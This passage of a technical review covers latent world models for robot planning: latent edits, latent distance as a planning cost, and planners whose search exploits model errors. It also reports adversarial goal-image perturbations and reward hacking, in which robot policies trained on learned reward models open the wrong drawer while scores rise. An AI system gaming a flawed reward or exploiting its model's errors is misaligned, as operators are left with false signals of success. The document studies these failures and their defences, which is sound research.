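### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | Size of model | Input | Outcome measured | Selectivity |
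|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position removal in Wan 2.2 | 5 billion parameters; 3,072 numbers per token | Video | Denoising loss | Much larger effect than two controls, but no check on which parts of the video suffer |
| Probe-direction shifts in IRIS | 10 layers; 256 numbers per token | Game frames | Size of the change in predicted tokens | No comparison with random directions |
| Velocity edit in the two-disc model | 496,200 parameters; 192 numbers in all | Positions and velocities | Agreement with a simulated 12-step trajectory | Controls for random edits, wrong disc and wrong time; checks on variables that should not change |

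The best evidence that a model can continue from an edited physical state comes from the smallest model, which never has to find an object in an image. The evidence about position in Wan comes from a realistic generator, but the outcome measured is much less specific. Neither experiment shows whether LeWorldModel would plan differently if someone edited its latent to rotate the block.

### Compact edits and distributed codes

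The four directions don't necessarily conflict with the 40 or more that direction of motion occupies in V-JEPA 2, because the two numbers measure different things. Liu and Chen counted the directions an edit needs to start a new trajectory, while Joseph and colleagues counted how many could be removed before probes stopped working. Information can enter a network through a few numbers and spread afterwards, as it does within a single step in the two-disc model. V-JEPA 2 also holds many tokens for each clip, and the information has already passed through several rounds of attention by the layers that Joseph and colleagues edited.

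The range of the edits matters too. Suppose a latent stores an angle $\theta$ as

$$h(\theta) = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta, \ldots, \cos 20\theta, \sin 20\theta).$$

Over a full turn, this curve occupies 40 dimensions, but a very small turn from any angle moves the latent along a single line, the tangent to the curve at that point. The V-JEPA 2 experiment had to redirect balls moving at angles all around the circle to one target angle. Liu and Chen instead made limited changes to horizontal and vertical velocity, which their model receives as separate numbers and may encode almost linearly.

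The two studies also found their directions in different ways, and the best direction for reading a variable is not always the best for changing it. Suppose a latent has two entries, $h = (s + n,\; n)$, where $s$ is the variable of interest and $n$ is something unrelated. A probe recovers $s$ exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But when only $s$ changes, the latent moves along $(1, 0)$. An edit along the probe's weights would also change $n$. Matched pairs avoid this problem because their differences show how the latent moves when the variable changes. The steering experiments on IRIS and V-JEPA 2 both used directions from probes.

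A fairer comparison would apply the matched-pair method to a video model. A simulator could render two clips that are identical until the ball turns. A researcher could then take the difference between their latents, restrict it to a few directions, and add it to the latents of a third clip. If V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor then forecast the turned path for several steps, a compact edit would be enough to change the forecast in a large model as well. If the forecast changed only when the edit included dozens of directions, the size of the code would matter for controlling the forecast as well as for decoding.

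## Distance to a goal latent as a planning cost

A model can forecast accurately and still plan badly, because the planner compares plans only by the squared distance between the predicted and goal latents, $J = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2$, without extracting the block's position from the forecast. This comparison relies on a smaller distance meaning that the task is closer to done, but the training of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM does not enforce this.

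### How a planner can prefer the failure

Suppose the task is to move a block to a target, and the encoder outputs two numbers, $z = (10g,\ 0.1b)$, where $g$ is the gripper's position and $b$ is the block's. Plan 1 puts the block on the target but leaves the gripper 0.1 units from where the goal image shows it. Plan 2 puts the gripper in exactly the right place but leaves the block 5 units from the target. Their costs are

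$$J_1 = (10 \times 0.1)^2 = 1, \qquad J_2 = (0.1 \times 5)^2 = 0.25 .$$

The planner picks Plan 2, which fails. Yet a linear probe can recover the block's exact position by multiplying the second number by 10. A success test that accepted any cost below 0.5 would also misclassify both plans.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that a model can predict perfectly and still have almost any ordering of latent distances, so better prediction would not fix the planning cost. If $h$ is an exact predictor and every latent is multiplied by an invertible matrix $T$, then $T\,h(T^{-1}z, a)$ is an exact predictor for the new latents. In the example, an encoder that output $(0.1g,\ 10b)$ would hold the same information and support the same predictions, but the planner would choose Plan 1.

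SIGReg removes some of this freedom by pushing all directions of the latent towards equal variance. Kang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models*, work out the consequence for a linear encoder $A$ whose latent has as many entries as the state $x$. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the state in the training data, equal variance means $A\Sigma A^\top = sI$ for some constant $s$, and the cost becomes

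$$\lVert A(x - x_g)\rVert^2 = s\,(x-x_g)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-x_g).$$

For independent variables, this divides each squared error by that variable's variance in the training data. If the gripper ranges ten times as widely as the block, a 1 cm error in the block adds as much to the planning cost as a 10 cm error in the gripper. That weighting happens to suit the block task, but how much a variable moves in the recordings doesn't show how much it matters. In a small simulated system, Kang and colleagues reduced the noise until prediction error fell sharply, but the planner's choices remained about as far from the best available outcome as before.

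### How much of the distance reflects the task

Trained latents usually have many more entries than the state has variables. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the metric leverage of a latent direction as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two random latents. A principal component with variance $\lambda_j$ has leverage $2\lambda_j$. A probe can compensate for low leverage with a large weight, but the planner's cost has no adjustable weights.

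Their proposition states that a linear decoder can recover the state exactly even when distances in the latent are almost uncorrelated with distances in the state. In the proof, $d_q$ of the latent's $d_z$ entries hold the state variables, scaled by $\alpha$, and the others hold unrelated values with a variance of 1. The correlation between the two squared distances is then

$$\rho = \left(1 + \frac{d_z - d_q}{\alpha^4 d_q}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

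With 192 entries, six state variables and $\alpha = 0.1$, the correlation is about 0.002. SIGReg would discourage such a small scale, but even with equal variance ($\alpha = 1$), the correlation is only $\sqrt{6/192}$, or about 0.18, because the other 186 entries dominate the distance.

Hu and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between latent distance and task-state distance in trained models, using pairs of held-out frames. They also trained two variants of LeWorldModel. The first uses distance calibration, an added loss that rewards agreement between the two kinds of distance:

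$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2,\ \lVert q_i - q_j\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $q$ is the task state, with its variables rescaled to comparable ranges. Each training step uses 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within short clips and half from different episodes. The other variant is a control that learns to predict $q$ from the latent, which makes the state easier to decode without requiring it to affect distance. In PointMaze, a task not used earlier, the agent moves a ball through a maze.

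| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel with calibration | LeWorldModel with state prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

LeWorldModel's correlation on Cube is zero, although a linear probe on the same model recovers the cube's position with an R² of about 0.99. Training the latent to predict the state hardly changes any of the correlations, so improving a probe score does not by itself fix the planning cost.

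A high correlation is not enough for good planning either. On Push-T, DINO-WM has a far higher correlation than LeWorldModel, but at the largest search budget it succeeded in 74.8% of episodes, compared with 92.3% for LeWorldModel. Its rollout error, relative to the spread of its latents, was eight times LeWorldModel's. The calibrated model and the state-prediction control also planned about equally well on Push-T (94.8% and 94.5%) despite correlations of 0.77 and 0.18. One likely reason is that the measurement compares frames from across the dataset, whereas a planner only has to rank the outcomes it can reach from one starting point.

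### Decision-metric alignment

*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* calls a latent cost decision-metric aligned if, for any two candidate plans, the one with the lower latent cost also ends closer to the goal in the real environment. To measure this on Push-T, the paper takes 30 start–goal pairs and samples 64 random plans for each. It runs every plan in both the model and the simulator, computes the rank correlation between latent cost and true distance to the goal for each pair, and averages the correlations.

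A second measurement, on 15 pairs, tracks rank correlations as the cross-entropy search narrows. The table shows them for the first round, the middle of the search and the 30 best plans of the last round. All the models had trained for one pass through the data. The goal-action loss trains a small network to infer the demonstrator's next action from the current latent and a later latent.

| Model | Random plans | First round | Middle | Final 30 plans | Success |
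|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel without SIGReg | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 2.0% |
| LeWorldModel | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| With inverse-dynamics loss | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 64.0% |
| With inverse-dynamics and goal-action losses | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

The cost can separate promising plans from poor ones at the start, but by the end it ranks plans almost at random for every model. Some of this decline is unavoidable because the surviving plans have similar outcomes, and it does no harm if they are all good. The decline was smaller on Reacher, where LeWorldModel still had a correlation of 0.22 at the end.

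Rank agreement explains only part of the difference in success. The last two models rank random plans equally well, yet their success rates differ by almost 29 percentage points. The definition of true distance may hide something important, because it adds up raw differences in position (in pixels), block angle (in radians) and pusher velocity. Turning the block halfway round therefore counts for about as much as moving it 3 pixels, so the measure barely reflects the angle, which must be within 20 degrees for success. Each model also comes from a single training run.

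The paper gives a condition that guarantees a correct ranking. Let $c_i$ and $c_j$ be the true distances to the goal after two plans, with $c_i$ the smaller. Suppose the encoder multiplies every true distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted final latent is never off by more than $\epsilon$. The planner then ranks the two plans correctly whenever

$$\mu\,c_j > L\,c_i + 2\epsilon .$$

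If $\mu = 1$ and $L = 3$ latent units per centimetre, and $\epsilon = 0.5$, a plan that ends 2 cm from the goal is guaranteed to rank above only those plans that end more than 7 cm away. The guarantee therefore disappears as the search narrows and the candidates become more alike. Rankings can still be correct without it. Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $L$ for these models.

The rank statistics in *Decision-Metric Alignment* imply that LeWorldModel's planning cost put about 62% of pairs of random Push-T plans in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Kang and colleagues report 59% for recorded action sequences on Push-T and 54% on Cube. Random plans are a poor test on Cube because most never touch the cube and so end at the same true distance from the goal.

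### The TwoRoom detour

Suppose the dot in TwoRoom is 10 pixels from the dividing wall, the goal is directly opposite, 10 pixels from the wall on the other side, and the door is 60 pixels along the wall. The dot and the goal are only 20 pixels apart in a straight line, but the route through the door is about 122 pixels long. The dot has to move away from the goal to get through the door, so a planning cost based on distance to the goal latent would increase along part of the route, even if the latent consisted of the dot's exact coordinates.

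An ordinary distance also cannot represent that some changes are easier to make than to undo because, as Sommer and Schilling point out, it is the same in both directions. Pushing a cup off a table takes one action, while putting it back takes many, if the robot can do it at all.

The wall only partly explains LeWorldModel's failures in TwoRoom. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao et al., 2026) maps the distance to the goal latent by encoding an image of the dot at every permitted point on a 4-pixel grid. The maps had a low-cost area around the goal, as they should, but also had others far from it. In every failed episode, the dot got stuck in one place for the rest of the attempt.

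For one goal, the rank correlation between latent distance and shortest-route length was 0.91 for positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over all positions. In TwoRoom, a dot within 16 pixels of the goal counts as a success, so in this example latent distance was reliable only at positions that already counted as successes.

These results help settle whether the TwoRoom shortfall comes from the dynamics or the planning, which Maes et al. left open. You et al. replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. With the usual cost, success fell from 92% to 84% for goals 25 steps away and from 24% to 19% for goals 75 steps away. With a different cost and the same exact predictions, success was 100% at both distances. The test used 100 start–goal pairs, but the differences are large enough to attribute the shortfall to the cost.

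### Why distant states look equally far away

*Beyond a Single Latent Space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical explanation for why latent distance loses information at long range. If two latents each have 192 independent entries drawn from a standard normal distribution, the distance between them averages 19.6, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Once two states are far enough apart that their latents are no longer correlated, moving them further apart hardly changes the latent distance. In TwoRoom, LeWorldModel's latent distances approach this level when states are only a short physical distance apart.

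This flattening makes prediction errors more harmful. Zhao and colleagues show that the planner will always rank two outcomes correctly if the difference between their latent distances to the goal exceeds the sum of the two prediction errors. Far from the goal, that difference may be very small.

The latents still contain the dot's position. A TwoRoom image depends on two coordinates, so the latents form a two-dimensional sheet, or manifold, in a 192-dimensional space. You and colleagues propose that this sheet is curved. SIGReg probably contributes to the curvature, because a flat sheet could not spread out equally in all 192 directions. Where the sheet bends back towards the goal latent, a position far from the goal in the room gets a low cost.

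The evidence comes from reducing the latents to two dimensions. In a map made with UMAP, which relies on which latents are close neighbours, distances had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the dot's physical distances. With principal component analysis, which projects the latents onto a plane, the correlation was 0.52.

### Alternatives to straight-line distance

You and colleagues measure distance along the sheet. They encode a random sample of training frames, connect pairs of latents that are among each other's 15 nearest neighbours, and compute the shortest path between every two points $v_i$ and $v_j$ of the resulting graph. If $D_{ij}$ is the length of that path, the cost of a predicted latent $\hat z$ is

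$$C(\hat z, z_g) = \min_{i,j}\big(\lVert \hat z - v_i\rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - z_g\rVert\big),$$

where $v_i$ is one of the four graph points nearest to $\hat z$ and $v_j$ one of the four nearest to $z_g$. If $\hat z$ and $z_g$ are already close neighbours, the method uses the ordinary distance. When You and colleagues replaced $D_{ij}$ with the straight-line distance between the same points, success on TwoRoom at 75 steps fell from 94.6% to 41.3%. The benefit therefore comes from following the graph and not just from staying close to the training data.

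Sommer and Schilling train a value function, or critic, to estimate how many steps remain between a latent and the goal latent. The critic learns from recorded sequences by making its estimate for each state consistent with its estimate for the next one, which lets it combine parts of different recordings. With the usual cross-entropy search, the critic greatly improved planning on TwoRoom but reduced success on Reacher by about 11 points at a tolerance of 0.1 radians and 17 at 0.05. The larger drop at the tighter tolerance may mean that the critic is too imprecise near the goal. The search also contributed to the drop, since a planner trained specifically to use the critic reached 95.3% success at 0.05 radians.

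A simpler way to estimate progress is to count steps. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a cost to equal $j - i$ for frames $i$ and $j$ of the same recording, with $i$ before $j$, and to be large for frames from different recordings. The count is only an upper limit on the steps needed, because a demonstrator may take a roundabout route.

On Push-T, this learned temporal cost tracked elapsed time better than latent distance did (rank correlation 0.91 versus 0.79), but it led to worse plans. Using the same trained model, Bai and Xiong measured 69% success with the temporal cost and 86% with latent distance. Most of the extra failures came after the pusher had reached the block. These late failures averaged 14.3 per 50 episodes with the temporal cost and 6.0 with latent distance. Time to completion is a poor guide to the last small corrections of position and angle. Switching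 to latent distance near the block raised success only to 77.6%.

Kang and colleagues keep the ordinary distance but change the regulariser so that the model can learn a different variance for each latent direction. They cap the largest variance at twice the smallest. This method needs no labels, but the model learns variances that help prediction, which may not suit the task.

The table compares these methods on the standard tests, mostly with goals about 25 steps away. The number before each arrow is the success rate in percent with ordinary distance, and the number after it is the rate with the repair. The baselines differ between studies, so only numbers within the same cell are directly comparable.

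| Repair | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance calibration (Hu and colleagues) | 87.8 → 99.7 | 82.3 → 82.2 | 92.3 → 94.8 | 67.6 → 73.9 | True task state for the training frames; retraining |
| Learned variances (Kang and colleagues) | 87 → 93 | 86 → 89 | 96 → 97 | 74 → 79 | No labels; retraining |
| Graph distance (You and colleagues) | 91.4 → 99.8 | 99.6 → 99.4 | 90.6 → 91.2 | 47.6 → 57.9 | A sample of training frames; no labels or retraining |
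| Learned value (Sommer and Schilling) | 84.0 → 100.0 | 80.3 → 63.3 | Not tested | 74.0 → 80.0 | Recorded sequences; a new network, but no change to the world model |
| Temporal progress (Bai and Xiong) | 99.0 → 100.0 | 95.0 → 97.0 | 86.0 → 69.0 | Lower than 82.2 | The order of frames in each recording; retraining |

The temporal-progress row compares two costs on one model trained with the temporal loss. That training also seems to improve planning with ordinary distance. On Cube, ordinary distance succeeded 82.2% of the time on this model, compared with 68.0% on LeWorldModel. The Reacher gain is less secure because it depends on scoring the whole predicted path. When Bai and Xiong scored only the final latent, the temporal cost reached 74% and LeWorldModel reached 86%.

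Distance calibration did well on TwoRoom even though it was trained to match the straight-line distance between positions, which ignores the wall. This suggests that at 25 steps, the detour around the wall matters less than the false low-cost areas. Calibration needs more information than any of the other repairs because, like the physical-state targets described earlier, it depends on state labels and on someone's choice of which variables matter.

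Ordinary distance does much worse when the goal is further away. The next table gives results for goals 100 steps away, except for the graph-distance result on TwoRoom, which uses 75. The table also includes a model from Zhao and colleagues, which learns a second latent for long-range planning. The planner uses that latent to choose intermediate goals and returns to the original latent for the final approach.

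| Repair | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph distance | 27.3 → 94.6 | 80.6 → 100.0 | 12.8 → 27.9 | 34.8 → 50.6 |
| Learned value | 13.3 → 73.0 | Not tested | Not tested | 58.0 → 77.7 |
| Second latent | 27.0 → 92.5 | 75.7 → 93.3 | 20.0 → 41.3 | 54.2 → 67.8 |

The second latent needs recorded actions but no state or reward labels. The method also adds intermediate goals and trains on longer predictions, so its improvement over LeWorldModel is not due to the planning cost alone. The second latent does matter, because when Zhao and colleagues kept the intermediate goals but used a single latent for everything, success on TwoRoom was 47%, compared with 93% for the full model.

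Graph distance gives the clearest evidence about the planning cost because it changes nothing else. It adds at most 7% to the time for each search. Quadrupling the number of candidate plans with ordinary distance raised success by no more than 3.2 points on any task. The main reservation is that You et al. took their starts and goals from episodes used to train the world model, although they left those episodes out of the graph. A goal unlike anything in the recordings might have no useful neighbours.

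Contact remains difficult even with a better cost. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube and a gripper holding it can have neighbouring latents, but only the second can lift it. When You and colleagues combined graph distance with exact predictions from the simulator, success at 100 steps was 74% on Cube and 36% on Push-T.

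## What optimisation does to latent costs and learned rewards

The misrankings described so far appear even among random plans. Search adds another problem, since a planner picks the plan with the best score, and a plan can score well either because it is good or because the model is wrong in its favour.

Let the predicted cost of a plan be $\hat c = c + e$, the true cost plus an error. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed across the candidates, the share of a difference in predicted cost that is real is, on average,

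$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

Suppose the true costs of the first candidates have a standard deviation of 3 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. True cost then accounts for 90% of the variance in predicted cost, so the plan with the lowest predicted cost is probably a good one. Once the search has narrowed to similar plans, the standard deviation of their true costs might be 0.5. True cost then accounts for only 20% of the variance, and the planner is selecting mostly for error. The model's errors are no larger than before, so a test on ordinary data would not reveal the problem.

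### Plans that get worse with more search

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures this effect in released world models. When the model predicts that a plan will reach the goal, the paper calls the plan genuine if executing it reaches the goal and adversarial if it does not. The term "adversarial" alludes to adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier mislabels them.

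Tian and colleagues' clearest case is DINO-WM on Wall, a navigation task much like TwoRoom. They ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds and executed the current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. In a longer run, it was 28% after 60 rounds. The predicted cost kept falling even as the success rate declined.

The true cost, which is the latent distance between the goal and the frame the simulator actually reached, began to rise after round 11. This rise was therefore due to errors in the predictions, separate from any flaw in latent distance. The share of a difference in predicted cost that carried over to true cost fell from 85% at round 10 to 44% at round 20.

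Tian and colleagues summarise such losses as an adversarial rate:

$$\frac{\text{problems solved in some round but failed by the final plan}}{\text{problems solved in some round}} .$$

On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems at some point during the search, but 64 of them (52%) later failed. This failure rate was between 14% and 68% for seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% for the other six. With the cross-entropy method, LeWorldModel's rate was 47% on Reacher, 16% on Cube, 8% on Push-T and 7% on TwoRoom. The rate probably overstates the harm done by extra search, because plans can switch between success and failure from round to round. On Wall, the planner never solved more than about 83 problems in the same round.

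Much of the Wall result also comes from a mismatch in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, with a normal validation loss, and the search found plans with oversized actions that exploit the mismatch. Wall is good evidence that search can find a defect that ordinary tests miss, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to other models. On Cube, where 97% of the planned actions stayed within the range of the training data, success fell only from 68% to 64%.

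The model's own output barely predicts which plans will fail. Among plans for problems that the planner had already solved, predicted cost separated later failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance between the predicted final latent and the training data did no better than chance. This makes sense, since the planner has already selected for predictions that look like success.

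### The round-trip check

A plan does contain one thing to check the prediction against, namely its actions. If the model predicts that an agent moves 2 cm while the plan tells it to move 4 cm, something is wrong. Tian and colleagues turn this into a penalty:

1. Train a small network $g$ on recorded data to infer, from two consecutive latents, the sum of the five actions between them.
2. During planning, have the world model predict the latents for each candidate plan.
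3. Apply $g$ to each consecutive pair of predicted latents, and compare the result with the sum of the planned actions, $s(a_t)$.
4. Average the squared differences over the plan's $H$ blocks of five actions, and add the result to the planning cost.

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde c = \hat c + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\,r .$$

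The two standard deviations, computed over the candidates in one round, put the terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. The world model needs no retraining.

The check uses the sum of the actions because these models predict only one latent for every five actions. Moving 3 cm and then 1 cm ends in the same place as moving 1 cm and then 3 cm, so the order cannot be inferred from the latents. On TwoRoom, a network recovered the sum with an R² of 0.96 but the individual actions with an R² of −0.04. An earlier method, ACID, compares individual actions, so it also penalises good plans when several actions share one latent.

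The table gives the success rate of the final plan after 30 rounds, executed without replanning.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Actions limited to the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Search stopped early, at a round chosen on other problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 61% | Not reported | Not reported |
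| Check on individual actions | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Model fine-tuned on corrected positions, no check | 82% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

On Wall, the check comes within 6 points of the corrected model, a gap that could be due to chance. It doesn't require knowing that the data were wrong, and it adds at most 3.1% to planning time. It also raised the success rate of a second sampling planner, MPPI, from 56% to 94% on Wall with another released model, JEPA-WM.

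The check has limits. Once the penalty is part of the cost, the planner also searches for plans that satisfy the check. Success on Wall fell from 76% with 30 rounds to 65% with 60, which suggests that a long enough search finds errors the check misses. The check also brought no significant gain where the adversarial rate was already low, and it sometimes lowered success, as with JEPA-WM on Push-T, where success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore advise measuring the adversarial rate first, which takes about 50 problems.

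A plan can also pass the check and still fail because the cost is misleading. If the model correctly predicts that the dot will end up in one of TwoRoom's false low-cost areas, the actions and the predicted latents are consistent.

### Small changes to the goal image

The planning cost also depends on how the encoder reads the goal image. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, changed Push-T goal images by at most 4/255 per pixel, too little for a person to notice. LeWorldModel's success rate over 300 episodes fell from 87% to 32%, although the model, planner and true goal were unchanged. Random noise twice as large had almost no effect.

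A test with random noise would therefore have made the encoder look more robust than it is. An image has about 150,000 numbers, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the latent, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel. The encoder is reliable on ordinary frames and noisy versions of them, but its training does not limit how sharply the latent can change between those frames and other images close to them. SIGReg does not set such a limit because it shapes only the distribution of latents over the training frames.

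A separate probe applied to the altered images also estimated the block's pose incorrectly, so a reward computed from that probe would have been wrong too. Monitoring surprise, the gap between a predicted latent and the observed one, can't detect an altered goal image because the model never predicts the goal.

Bhosikar and colleagues also refine the earlier finding that LeWorldModel's latent distance barely tracks the Push-T state. They reproduce the overall rank correlation of 0.13 but find 0.41 among the closest 5% of pairs. Moving the block 16 pixels shifts the latent 59% as far as switching to an unrelated scene does, and moving it 32 pixels shifts it 88% as far. Zhao and colleagues found the same flattening in TwoRoom. The direction of the shift also changes as the block moves, so a fixed linear edit to the encoder is unlikely to remove the weakness.

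### When success and failure rise together

Robots can also learn from a reward model, a network that scores an attempt at a task from camera images and an instruction. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the robot's policy in search of behaviour that scores highly.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer, a published reward model, to train simulated policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted an episode as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer instead. As a control, they trained other policies on the simulator's own measure of task completion.

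| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The success rate alone would give the false impression that Robometer was working. Its overall accuracy before training was also misleading, with an AUROC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures but 0.54 against wrong-object failures alone. The overall figure was high because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

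Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises a reward $R$ but penalises departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$, the ideal policy gives each execution $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi^\star(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of executions succeed and score 0.80, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.75, and 69% fail in other ways and score 0.10. With $\beta = 0.5$, successes rise to 36% and wrong-drawer failures to 27%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though the reward ranks success highest.

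Luo and colleagues also used the formula before training to predict which of three arrangements in a cube-stacking task would lead Robometer to reinforce stacking the wrong cube. Wrong stacks rose only in that arrangement, from 20% to 69%. The drawer problem also occurred on a real robot, where wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on task completion.

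### Dream2Reward and the direction of change

Many reward models estimate progress, or how far along a successful execution a frame appears to be. Such a model learns from successful demonstrations to score later-looking frames higher, but those demonstrations don't show how to score a frame in which a cup has been dropped beside the shelf it was meant for. That frame may resemble the last stage of a success, so the score can stay high after the drop.

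Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. None reliably detected when an execution lost progress, and the best F1 from a single camera view was 0.37. General-purpose models detected dropped objects more easily than objects placed at the wrong destination, which look like progress unless the evaluator checks the instruction.

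Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, score the latest change instead of the apparent stage. A frozen image encoder turns each frame into a latent. A second network, trained only on successful robot executions and videos of people handling objects, receives the instruction and four past frames and predicts the latent half a second later. If $u$ is the observed change in the latent, $v$ is the predicted successful change, and $m$ is the length of the shorter divided by the length of the longer, the reward is

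$$R = m\cos(u,v) - 0.3\,(1-m),$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Movement in the right direction but half as far as predicted scores 0.35. Standing still scores −0.3, and a full-sized move in the opposite direction scores −1.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave. Policies trained with Dream2Reward reached nearly full success on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine, a progress-based model, solved neither. On the microwave task, the fifth of training checkpoints with the highest Robo-Dopamine reward had a true success rate of 0.5%, compared with 100% for the corresponding Dream2Reward checkpoints. This is direct evidence that Dream2Reward holds up under optimisation, but it covers only two tasks and a comparison with one other model.

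On a real robot, Zhang and colleagues used each reward to label a fixed set of recordings, then used the labels to guide a policy. Over 200 trials per method across four tasks, the success rate was 34.5% with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 17% without a learned reward. Dream2Reward's gain over no learned reward is convincing, but its lead over Robometer is 13 trials, which could be chance.

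Dream2Reward also separated successful from failed real executions with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Robometer. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and every failure came from a policy, so a score that only recognised human-guided movement would do well. The reward compares changes in the whole latent, so if the arm moves as expected but a small object does not, the arm may dominate the reward, as it can dominate latent distance.

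### DiTaR and visual distractors

A reward based on change can still respond to irrelevant changes, such as a moving shadow. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiTaR, which tries to remove such distractors before computing the reward. DiTaR starts from the latents of the video generator Wan and trains in two stages.

In the first stage, a decoder reconstructs the later part of a clip from the earlier part, the instruction and a small latent. Since the instruction already describes the task, the small latent tends to hold everything else the decoder needs. In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze these networks, remove the instruction from the decoder's input and train a second small latent to supply the missing information. This latent should therefore hold what the video reveals about the task.

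Another network learns to predict the second latent from past frames and the instruction. If $e_t$ is its error, the reward is the recent change in how well the video fits the prediction:

$$r_t = e^{-e_t} - e^{-e_{t-4}} .$$

Li and colleagues added this reward to each simulated task's success signal and compared it with three other rewards learned from video. For the real robot, they used each reward to label the same 150 demonstrations for offline training. The table gives final success rates.

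| Learned reward | MetaWorld, 12 tasks | ManiSkill, 4 tasks | Real robot, 3 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% | Not tested |
| VIPER (likelihood of the video) | 39.9% | 40.9% | 16.7% |
| Diffusion Reward (uncertainty of a video model) | 13.1% | 30.8% | 26.7% |
| ReWiND (progress) | 65.2% | 55.0% | 43.3% |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |

In five of the six simulated comparisons, using the rival rewards gave worse results than using no learned reward. A poor reward can evidently outweigh a correct but infrequent success signal. The real-robot result is less precise because it comes from 30 trials per method.

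The separation seems to matter, since success on MetaWorld fell to 67.2% when Li and colleagues replaced the second latent with one from ordinary reconstruction. Shifting the camera on MetaWorld changed DiTaR's reward by 24%, compared with 43% to 60% for the other rewards. But "task-relevant" here means what the instruction supplied to the decoder, and an instruction to lift a cup does not specify the cup's angle. Li and colleagues did not probe the latent for object pose or contact. In simulation, the policy also always received the true success signal, so the simulation results don't show how well DiTaR would work as the only reward.

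### What the defences have caught

Replanning corrects errors that become visible in the next frame. On Wall, where the standard protocol also stops each search after 10 rounds, replanning raised success to 88%, and the round-trip check added only one percentage point. On Cube, replanning alone reached 70% and the check raised this to 81%, so replanning left some errors uncorrected. Replanning does not correct a wrongly encoded goal, because the planner uses the same goal latent each time. The planner in the goal-image experiments already replanned.

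**Uncertainty estimates** have been less effective. Penalising disagreement among predictors helped on Wall, but less than the round-trip check did. Disagreement doesn't reveal a mistake that all the predictors have learned from the same data. None of the 27 evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested could indicate that the camera view was insufficient, and most of those given two frames to compare still indicated progress when the view showed nothing of the task.

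*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) obtained well-calibrated confidence from a small reward network on frozen image features. The calibration and test recordings came from the same mix of expert and random behaviour, so the result may not hold for a policy that has learned to seek high scores. The network also ranked frames from random behaviour much less accurately than frames from experts, which matters because a policy learning from scratch starts by behaving randomly.

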